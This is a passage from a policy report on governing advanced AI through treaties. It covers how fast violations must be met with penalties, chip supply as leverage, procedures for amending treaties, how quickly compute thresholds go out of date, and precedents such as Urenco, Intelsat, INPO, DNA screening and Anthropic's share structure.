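Cheating is a bad bet. Now suppose the inspectors are just as likely to detect the run but do so only after day 100. The government keeps the model whether they catch it or not:

100 − 0.8 × 30 = 76

Cheating is now very attractive. The penalty would have to exceed 125 points to deter it, which is more than the model is worth.

Other governments therefore have to detect the violation, agree that it is one and act within 100 days. Nuclear diplomacy has been far slower. The IAEA's board took almost eleven months after North Korea's declaration to report the country to the Security Council, and it reported Iran fifteen months after finding a breach. A violator could also cut the time available to about 50 days by doing the same training with 200,000 chips.

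Negotiators of an AI agreement could gain more time to respond to a violation by copying the 2015 Iran deal, which limited the equipment Iran could use as well as what it could produce. They might cap the number of chips at each site, or require the connections between chips to be too slow for large training runs, so that a country that wanted to cheat would first have to move or rewire thousands of machines.

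Members could also decide on the first penalty in advance. For example, chip deliveries might stop ten days after inspectors report an unexplained training run, unless the members vote to continue them. Delay would then hurt the accused country, as it did under the snapback. But inspectors sometimes make mistakes, so the automatic penalty should be easy to reverse. If the penalty instead released all the other members from their limits, a false alarm could restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

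The example assumes that the finished model gives a lasting advantage. If rivals could match it within a few months, a country would gain much less from breaking the agreement, and a penalty that came late might be enough to deter it.

### Chips as a lever

Only a few companies can produce advanced AI chips, so their governments could together deny chips to a violator without a Security Council vote. MIRI's draft treaty relies partly on a similar threat against countries that stay outside it.

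A supply cut-off works slowly, however, because it stops a country from expanding but doesn't disable the chips it already has. In the example, the violator has its 100,000 chips on the first day and would finish training long before it needed replacements. Stopping deliveries is therefore a better penalty for a country that is still building its computing power than for one that already has enough.

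Suppliers could increase their influence by delivering chips in stages. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before it received the key parts of its new reactors. Suppliers in an AI agreement could similarly release each year's chips only after inspectors had accounted for the previous year's. Suppliers would have to keep their own commitments too, or the buyer would have little reason to keep admitting inspectors.

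The threat of cutting off chips is weakest against the countries that matter most. The United States controls much of the chip industry. China already faces American export controls, so threatening to cut off chips it cannot buy has little effect, and the controls give it a strong reason to develop its own. Access to better chips could be a reward for accepting inspections, and losing that access would then be a real penalty. So far, however, the two governments have kept export controls out of their talks on AI incidents.

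### Can anyone coerce a great power?

Much of the record suggests that penalties do not stop powerful countries from leaving or suspending agreements. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and later left the Iran deal. Russia suspended its participation in New START. Neither country faced a penalty that changed its decision. A council without vetoes, like the one in MIRI's draft, could outvote the United States or China but could not make them obey. Finke deliberately assumes a pessimistic case, in which great powers comply mainly to protect their reputations.

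Great powers also comply because their rivals can stop complying. Under START I, neither side could punish the other, but each knew that if it built far more missiles, the other would do the same. If the United States discovered that China was training models above an agreed limit, it could resume its own training without anyone's permission. Verification between great powers therefore serves mainly as an early warning of violations.

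China would have good reason to insist on faster detection of violations than the United States needs for its own security. Finke assumes that American models remain about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With that gap, a Chinese violation that lasted a few months might only narrow the American lead, while an American violation of the same length could make the lead too large for China to close.

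Force, such as the sabotage of data centres that *Superintelligence Strategy* envisages, is a poor substitute. The attacks on Iran show that bombs can wreck known sites, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. Covert cyber sabotage would be less dangerous, but the victim might mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

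Finke mentions a more ambitious proposal, in which the members would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt AI development by withholding its key. The agreement would then rely on something closer to a physical limit than a promise. But companies and public services would depend on the same chips, and a government would have to trust a rival not to use its key in an unrelated dispute.

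Smaller countries are much easier to coerce, provided the United States and China agree. Neither would then have much reason to veto penalties against a third country, and together they could limit its supply of chips.

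## How can an agreement keep up with a changing technology?

An agreement can become useless even if every country obeys it, because engineers may find a way around its rules. Governments then have to change the rules, and how long this takes depends largely on the method they wrote into the treaty. The table lists seven methods, roughly from slowest to fastest.

| Method | Case | Time taken | Who can block it | What states gave up |
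|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal amendment** | More seats on the aviation council | Almost 10 years | Just over a third of members, by not ratifying | Very little |
| **Review conference** | Genetic engineering and biological weapons | One meeting about every 5 years | Any member | Nothing |
| **Framework convention, then protocol** | Ozone layer | Under 4 years | Nobody, but any state can stay out | Nothing until they join the protocol |
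| **Tacit acceptance** | Ship safety | Usually 18–24 months | Over a third of members, or the owners of half the world's shipping | Silence counts as consent |
| **Simplified change to an annex** | Novichok nerve agents | 20 months from proposal, 6 from the vote | Over a third of those voting | The right to refuse a new listing |
| **Adjustment by vote** | Faster phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals | 6 months' notice, then usually under a year | Over a third of those voting, or half of either the richer or the developing countries | The right to refuse a faster schedule |
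| **Standards set by a council** | Aviation | About 8 months from adoption | Over half of members | Silence counts as consent, but states can opt out |

### Amendments and review conferences

A formal amendment is slow because governments have to repeat much of the process of making a treaty. In October 2016, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, agreed to add four seats to its 36-seat council. The change needed 128 ratifications, so a government's inaction delayed it as much as opposition did. ICAO received the 128th, from Ecuador, in June 2026.

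Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. A formal amendment fails if any state votes against it, and otherwise takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. This protects governments that accepted intrusive inspections on particular terms, but it makes the main text almost impossible to change. The IAEA avoided this kind of problem by offering its Additional Protocol as a separate agreement, which states could refuse.

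At a review conference, members can agree on how to interpret a treaty without changing its text. In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention declared that it covers artificially created agents as well as natural ones, which removed any doubt about genetic engineering. This required consensus but no ratifications. However, a review conference can't easily impose new duties. The 1986 declaration worked because the convention's ban was already broad enough to cover artificial agents.

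### How the ozone treaties sped up

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. The EPA's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* explains that this framework convention required no controls on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the protocol entered into force in January 1989, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline*.

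A reluctant government could join the ozone convention and stay out of the Montreal Protocol, so it had less reason to obstruct the others. But a framework convention, such as the one Singapore proposes for AI, does not guarantee quick protocols, as the UN climate convention showed. The discovery of the ozone hole probably did more to speed up the Montreal Protocol than the legal design did.

The protocol's first limits were modest. Richer countries had to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1998. New measurements then showed that the damage was worse than expected. In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of CFCs in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996.

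The parties to the Montreal Protocol could act quickly because the treaty has two procedures for change. To control a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, they can make an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification. The adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 took effect in 1993, and the amendment agreed at the same meeting took effect in 1994. It took until 2014 for every party to ratify all four amendments made in the 1990s.

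Under the *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat must send out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. The parties first try to reach consensus, but can decide by a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The decision normally takes effect six months after the parties are notified, according to the treaty text quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Originally, the two-thirds also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the biggest users. The 1990 amendment replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and richer countries, according to the text published by UNEP.

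UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The parties have always agreed on them by consensus, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise. The power to make adjustments is narrow, since it covers only chemicals that every party has already agreed to control. Adding hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not harm ozone, took six years of discussion and a year of formal negotiations.

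Birmpili (2018), who headed the treaty's secretariat, reports in *Montreal Protocol at 30* that countries had phased out 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the protocol controls. Birmpili credits several features besides the adjustments, including regular scientific assessments, restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty, and a fund that had given developing countries more than $3.8 billion.

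AI would be a harder case than CFCs. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on MIRI's draft treaty, contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The size of a market and the value of a company aren't directly comparable, but AI is clearly the much larger industry. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a company told to stop training larger models has no obvious substitute to sell.

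### Adding Novichok to the chemical list

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. No Novichok agent was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, the lists that guide its inspectors. Members can change the schedules through a simplified procedure:

1. The head of the OPCW evaluates a member's proposal, and the organisation's council makes a recommendation.
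2. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved.
3. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
4. An approved change normally binds every member 180 days after notification.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents in October 2018. The council recommended the change in January 2019, but one state objected, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, reports that Russia dropped its opposition after other members accepted a Russian proposal to list more chemicals. Russia had removed chemicals from that proposal that the OPCW's staff considered unsuitable. The conference approved both proposals in November 2019, and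 the changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020).

This was the first change to the schedules since the convention entered into force in 1997. Without the objection, the first proposal would have taken effect around October 2019, about a year after its submission. The objection delayed the change by roughly eight months but led to a longer list that Russia accepted.

Members gave up the right to refuse a new listing, but the simplified procedure covers only technical and administrative matters. They cannot use it to change the rules on challenge inspections or some of the rules protecting confidential information.

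### When silence counts as consent

Shipping rules used to change only when enough governments, usually two-thirds, formally accepted an amendment. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to a 1960 convention on ship safety, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. The International Maritime Organization's *Conventions* explains how the organization's members solved this problem with "tacit acceptance". Under this procedure, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object, so a government that does nothing no longer delays it.

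Aviation standards change even faster. ICAO's council usually adopts a new standard in March, and it takes effect about four months later unless more than half of the member states disapprove. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a majority had never disapproved a standard in over 70 years. States should apply the standard by November, but a state can notify ICAO that its own rules will differ, which makes it less risky for governments to let the council act quickly.

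Tacit acceptance works less well when the change is expensive or politically important. In April 2025 a majority of IMO members approved a plan to charge ships for exceeding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that when members met to adopt the plan in October, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed switching to explicit acceptance. The shipping association BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) explains that this would probably have delayed the plan well beyond 2027, if it took effect at all. Members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*, and never voted on the switch.

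The dispute resumed in late November 2026, when several delegations argued that compulsory payments did not belong in that part of the pollution treaty, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The talks ended on 4 December with a three-page outline and no legal text. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that an American official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries supporting the plan. The outline is weaker than the original plan, and Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) puts the earliest start at 2029.

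A limit on AI training would be much more like the shipping charge than a new lifeboat standard. Governments might call the threshold a technical detail when they sign, but changing it could cost companies billions of dollars. Those who lost out would then have good reason to dispute the procedure for changing the threshold as well as the new threshold itself.

### Banning a purpose or listing the items

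Costanzi Research, which catalogues controlled chemicals, points out that using Novichok agents as weapons was illegal even before members of the Chemical Weapons Convention listed them, because the convention bans weapons according to their purpose. Listing the agents added duties to declare them and admit inspectors. A newly invented agent could therefore fall outside the inspection system for a while, even though the ban already covered its use as a weapon.

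A treaty that bans items by their purpose needs no updating, but somebody has to judge what each item is for. A list of specific items is easier to check but goes out of date, and a badly written one can take years to fix, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's members found with intrusion software.

An AI agreement could combine a ban with a list, as the chemical convention does, but a ban based on purpose would protect less against dangerous AI than it does against chemical weapons. Filling a shell with nerve agent is a deliberate act, whereas a company could build a dangerous model while intending only to sell office software. An AI ban would therefore have to cover what a model can do as well as what its developer intends, and inspectors would need some way to decide which models to examine.

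### How quickly does a compute threshold go out of date?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

Suppose developers triple the efficiency of training each year. After two years, they need only a ninth of the compute to reach the same capability:

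10²⁵ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model that the threshold would have covered in the first year can now stay well below it.

A tripling of efficiency each year is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. It studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. The plausible range for the halving time was five to 14 months. The table shows how much compute would match today's 10²⁵ FLOP at each rate.

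| Compute needed halves every | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 5 months | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |

At Epoch AI's middle estimate of the rate of progress, a developer in December 2026 would need about 9 × 10²³ FLOP to match what 10²⁵ FLOP could achieve when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. This is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI measured how well models predict text, not how dangerous they are, and its data predate the latest training methods.

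Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to catch only the most advanced models of the day has to rise because developers keep using more compute. Ansari's figure of a doubling every six months implies a sixteenfold rise in two years. If negotiators set a number without agreeing on its purpose, they would later disagree even about whether to raise or lower it.

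### Computation after training

A training threshold also does not count the computing a model does when people use it. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, tries many answers and checks them, or works alongside copies of itself. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning to answer a question, instead of its usual 1,000 tokens, uses roughly 100 times as much compute on that question, but its training compute stays the same.

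Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that, for some tasks, developers could cut training compute about tenfold without losing performance if the model used ten to 100 times as much compute on each answer. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might then match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP on those tasks. Using 100 times as much compute on every answer would be too expensive for a popular chatbot, but someone planning a single cyberattack might be willing to pay for it.

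Extra training after a model's first version is easier to cover, because a rule can add it to the model's training total. Limits on use are much harder to check. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models, which Scher says works only while none of them is dangerous.

### Schedules, tests and technical bodies

Negotiators could write a falling threshold into the agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol set dates for its cuts. Companies could plan ahead, and the parties wouldn't need a new vote each year. But the rate would be a guess, and the threshold would soon become too low to enforce. If the threshold fell to a third of its previous level each year, the number of H100 chips needed to reach it within a year would drop from about 800 to about 90 after two years and about ten after four. Inspectors would struggle to find such small sites, and the rule would cover many more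 harmless projects.

A threshold based on capability tests, as in Norway and Finland's call, would not need a guessed rate, but the tests would have to be reliable. Their results depend partly on how much compute the testers let the model use. If testers give a model ten minutes on a task, they may miss what it could do in a week. Tests therefore work better alongside a separate threshold that can identify which developers have to test their models.

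The third option is a technical body that can revise the threshold as evidence arrives. Wasil and colleagues recommend that any AI institution have strong technical expertise so that it can track breakthroughs and adapt its rules. Scher's proposed agency would monitor medium-sized training runs partly to learn whether AI capabilities were increasing and why. This would help it notice more efficient training methods before they made the limit obsolete.

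A technical body seems the best of the three methods, because nobody can predict the right threshold several years ahead. It could also use the other two, starting with a schedule and changing it when tests gave unexpected results. But it would need evidence that companies now keep secret, and governments would have to give it real power.

### Did the states consent?

Critics can object that a body with this power makes law that no country approved. A parliament might ratify a treaty with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and three years later officials abroad might lower it to 10²³, closing projects that were legal when the parliament voted. Defenders reply that the parliament consented to the procedure when it ratified the treaty. That is a good answer for small changes but a weaker one for changes that transform the original agreement, as the shipping dispute showed.

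Existing agreements offer several safeguards. The Montreal Protocol allows adjustments only for chemicals it already lists, and these require six months' notice and support from both richer and developing countries. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change within three months. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to make changes. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below it.

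Letting countries opt out of changes, as aviation does, would be a poor safeguard for an AI limit. If one country with large data centres ignored a stricter limit, the others would have little reason to obey it. It would be better to set a range in the treaty. The technical body could move the limit between, say, 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the members would have to hold a new vote on any change beyond that. Each parliament would then know the strictest limit it was accepting.

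The United States and China would probably still want a veto. Copying the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities would give each of them one if the two voted as their own group, because a majority of two requires both. Negotiators could make this veto less harmful by choosing the default carefully, as the Iran deal's negotiators did for the return of sanctions. If the threshold fell on a schedule unless both countries agreed to stop it, neither could keep an outdated threshold in place alone, although either could still leave the agreement.

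## Which companies and industry bodies have governed risky technologies?

Most treaties leave a dangerous technology with its owners and limit what they may do with it. Governments have occasionally owned the technology jointly instead, as the consultants of 1946 wanted for most of the nuclear industry. Companies in an industry have also policed one another, often after an accident frightened them all.

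### Urenco's shared centrifuges

In the 1960s, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany each worked on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo to set up a joint company, according to Bannink's history of the project. That company, Urenco, now supplies nuclear power stations around the world. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German energy companies share the rest.

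A Joint Committee decides who else may have the technology. Each of the three governments has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. According to Urenco, the committee considers technology transfers and changes in the company's ownership, so any one government can block them. A country that wants to host the centrifuges has to accept the same conditions in a further treaty. The United States did so in 1992 for a plant that Urenco planned to build there, and France did so in 2005, when the French company Areva wanted to buy half of the firm that makes the centrifuges. The treaty with France, published by the UK government, notes Areva's intention not to use the centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium. The American and French plants receive the centrifuges as "black boxes", which their operators can run but may not take apart.

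A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, got around these controls as an employee of a subcontractor. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant, helping translate secret German centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and a list of suppliers, and Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them.

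The governments' veto covered only official transfers, so it could not stop Khan, who was working as a translator, from copying documents. Shared ownership may have made the theft easier, because it brought German designs to a Dutch site. A joint AI project would have more to lose from such a theft. Pakistan needed years and many imported parts to build a working plant from Khan's drawings, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips.

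### Intelsat's weighted votes

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States had the best technology and could have built the system alone, but it chose a shared one, mainly to win support in poorer countries during the Cold War and to avoid a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. It also needed other countries' agreement on radio frequencies and ground stations.

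Members paid for the satellites and received a share of the returns, and their votes depended on how much they were expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for some decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

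COMSAT, a private American company, managed the Intelsat system and hired other firms to build the satellites. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969. The Europeans had accepted American control partly because the first agreement was temporary. Its replacement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, and under it COMSAT lost its management role by 1979. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

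### ICANN and the end of American stewardship

ICANN, a non-profit company founded in California in 1998, coordinates the top level of the worldwide directory of names that computers use to look up web addresses. Groups representing network operators, domain-name businesses and internet users choose most of its directors. Governments advise the board but have no vote on it.

For its first 18 years, ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve changes to the top of the directory. Other governments resented this, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In 2014, the United States offered to give up its role as long as no government or intergovernmental body took it over. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. New rules let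 the groups that take part in ICANN jointly reject its budget or remove its directors.

ICANN's power comes from its contracts with the companies that run domains such as .org. In 2020 it refused to let a private equity firm take over the .org registry after California's attorney general objected. In 2022 it declined Ukraine's request to cut off Russian domains, saying its role was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone.

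ICANN needs little enforcement because almost everyone gains from using the same directory, and a network that left would mostly isolate itself. A company that ignored a limit on AI training, however, could get ahead of those that obeyed it. ICANN is therefore a better precedent for common technical standards, such as a shared format for incident reports, than for limits on training.

### How nuclear operators police one another

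In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the American nuclear industry had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation whose board consists mostly of utility chief executives. The national commission that investigated the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

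INPO sent about twenty people to inspect each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks at the plant, checking equipment and watching how people worked, and INPO gave the site a confidential grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant that the plant should shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

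Poor grades also cost utilities money, because their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges lower premiums to the plants with the best grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that its oversight was equally strict, and would probably lose its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backs up INPO's peer pressure. From 1984 INPO repeatedly warned the owners of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about safety problems, including workers sleeping on the job. The owners did too little in response for more than two years, and in 1987 the NRC ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owners' recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

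In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that competent nuclear utilities cared about bad ones because, after Three Mile Island, executives believed that one more serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. They also had little reason to hide good ideas from each other, because most American utilities then had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers.

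American plants have since had far fewer emergency shutdowns and exposed their workers to much less radiation. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. Both organisations also missed acid corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel by the time workers discovered it in 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

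INPO now faces companies that do not see their fortunes as tied to one another's safety. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some said that it was too early to commit, or that INPO's methods might not suit small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because it considers the industry's own safety culture strong. This could be a mistake if that culture depends on the threat of inspection.

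### Self-policing with less behind it

Other industries adopted self-regulation without all the measures needed to enforce it. Chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its American members had cut their pollution no faster than comparable companies outside it. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and rarely punished members.

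The American Petroleum Institute was both the main standard-setter and the main lobbyist for the American oil industry. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The commission recommended a separate safety institute modelled on INPO, but the industry set up its new safety centre inside the Petroleum Institute. The commission also cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, under which large American investment banks assessed much of their own risk. The regulator's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

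### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists can order custom-made DNA online, and a customer could use some sequences to help build a dangerous virus. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check their customers and the sequences those customers ordered. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But no supplier had to join, and screening costs money and can delay orders.

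Tests have revealed large gaps in screening. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. AI created another problem, because it can redesign a harmful protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the known one. Developers updated their screening software in response. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four updated programs on short fragments of these redesigned sequences. Two detected them reliably, and the other two improved after further upgrades. Good software is therefore available, but only the 2023 test measured how suppliers handled orders.

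On 5 November 2026 the US government turned part of this voluntary practice into a requirement. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. The Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes experts who welcome the policy but point out that it does not cover machines already in use and gives the responsible agency no assured funding. Privately funded customers are also exempt, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to include them.

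Many suppliers want the law to require screening, according to Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. This makes sense because careful suppliers pay for screening that careless competitors skip. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Up to one supplier in five might still not screen, so they also want to make it hard for an attacker to find out which ones.

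### An Intelsat or a CERN for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. Weighted votes would let the United States keep most of the control and give its allies real influence. A small group could start quickly under a temporary agreement, as Intelsat's founders did after two years of preparation. They consider Intelsat a promising design if governments want such a project, but do not claim that the project is desirable.

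In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill proposes that a small group of democracies run the project and ban the most advanced AI training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. MacAskill's main aims are to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI, which would allow it to slow down when necessary, and to guard against one country using AGI to become a dictatorship.

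The comparison between AI and Intelsat is weakest on rivals and ownership. The Soviet Union was far behind in communications satellites and had little need for an international system, so the Americans could leave it out and lose little. China has capable AI companies and would have strong reason to race against a project that excluded it. American government agencies had also paid for much of the early satellite research and controlled all the rockets, whereas private companies own most AI chips and employ most of the leading researchers. Allies have more to offer now than they did then, because the United States depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. This dependence gives the United States more reason to share control, but it also lets the allies hold out for better terms.

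Another model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded near Geneva in 1954. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and pays according to its national income. CERN's founding convention bans military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" would pool money and chips for research, especially on safety. Others, such as the one Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made in 2023, would give a single secure laboratory exclusive rights to build the most advanced systems.

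CERN is a good precedent for shared safety research, which members could publish, but a poor one for an exclusive laboratory, which would have to keep its models secret. European governments also shared CERN because no country there could easily afford such large accelerators alone and no company wanted to sell what they produced. AI companies already have their own laboratories and a very profitable use for the results. Urenco is a closer precedent for an exclusive project, since its partners let other countries use its centrifuges without showing them the designs. An AI project could similarly let members use a model without giving them its weights.

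### A nuclear operators' institute for AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies have not said how it would enforce the standards.

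The AI companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. But most brokers must belong to FINRA by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but went ahead without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support in the administration. *Financial Crises Teach Us...* (Steele, 2026), a Roosevelt Institute commentary, argues that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The records of INPO and the investment banks support this.

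| Condition | Nuclear operators | DNA suppliers | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One failure hurts all** | Strongly | Partly | Partly: customers may just switch to a rival |
| **Little competition between members** | Yes, when INPO began | No | No |
| **A regulator that can stop them** | Yes | Only through federal purchases, in the US | No federal licensing in the US |
| **Pressure from insurers** | Strong | Weak | Mostly a proposal |
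| **Full membership** | All US plant operators | No | Three companies planning a body |
| **Agreed idea of good practice** | Largely | Increasingly | Still developing |

Competition may be the hardest condition to change. An engineer from one AI company who inspected another could learn secrets worth billions of dollars, and agreements between rivals to delay a product could break competition law. Permanent inspectors from outside the companies would reduce the risk to secrets, but they would need salaries high enough to attract experts, as INPO's staff do. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful and argue that industry bodies can make good use of companies' expertise, as they have in aviation and nuclear power. That is more plausible for sharing information about accidents, which benefits every member, than for holding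 back a profitable model.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a jointly owned insurer for AI companies, with the power to enforce standards and review incidents. If one company caused an expensive accident, the others would help pay for it, so they would have a reason to demand safety from it beforehand. But the worst accidents could cost far more than the insurer had, and a reckless company could stay out unless the law required it to have insurance.

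## Can AI companies be held to safety commitments through their own governance?

An industry body or auditor that finds a problem at an AI company usually has to rely on the company's directors to fix it. That may mean delaying a product worth billions of dollars, and the directors are more likely to do this if the people who appoint them would support it. In an ordinary company, those people are the shareholders, who mostly want profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give somebody else the power to appoint directors.

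### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The new shareholders got very little control. The company has five classes of share, which *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares with those of other technology companies.

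| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| **N** | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
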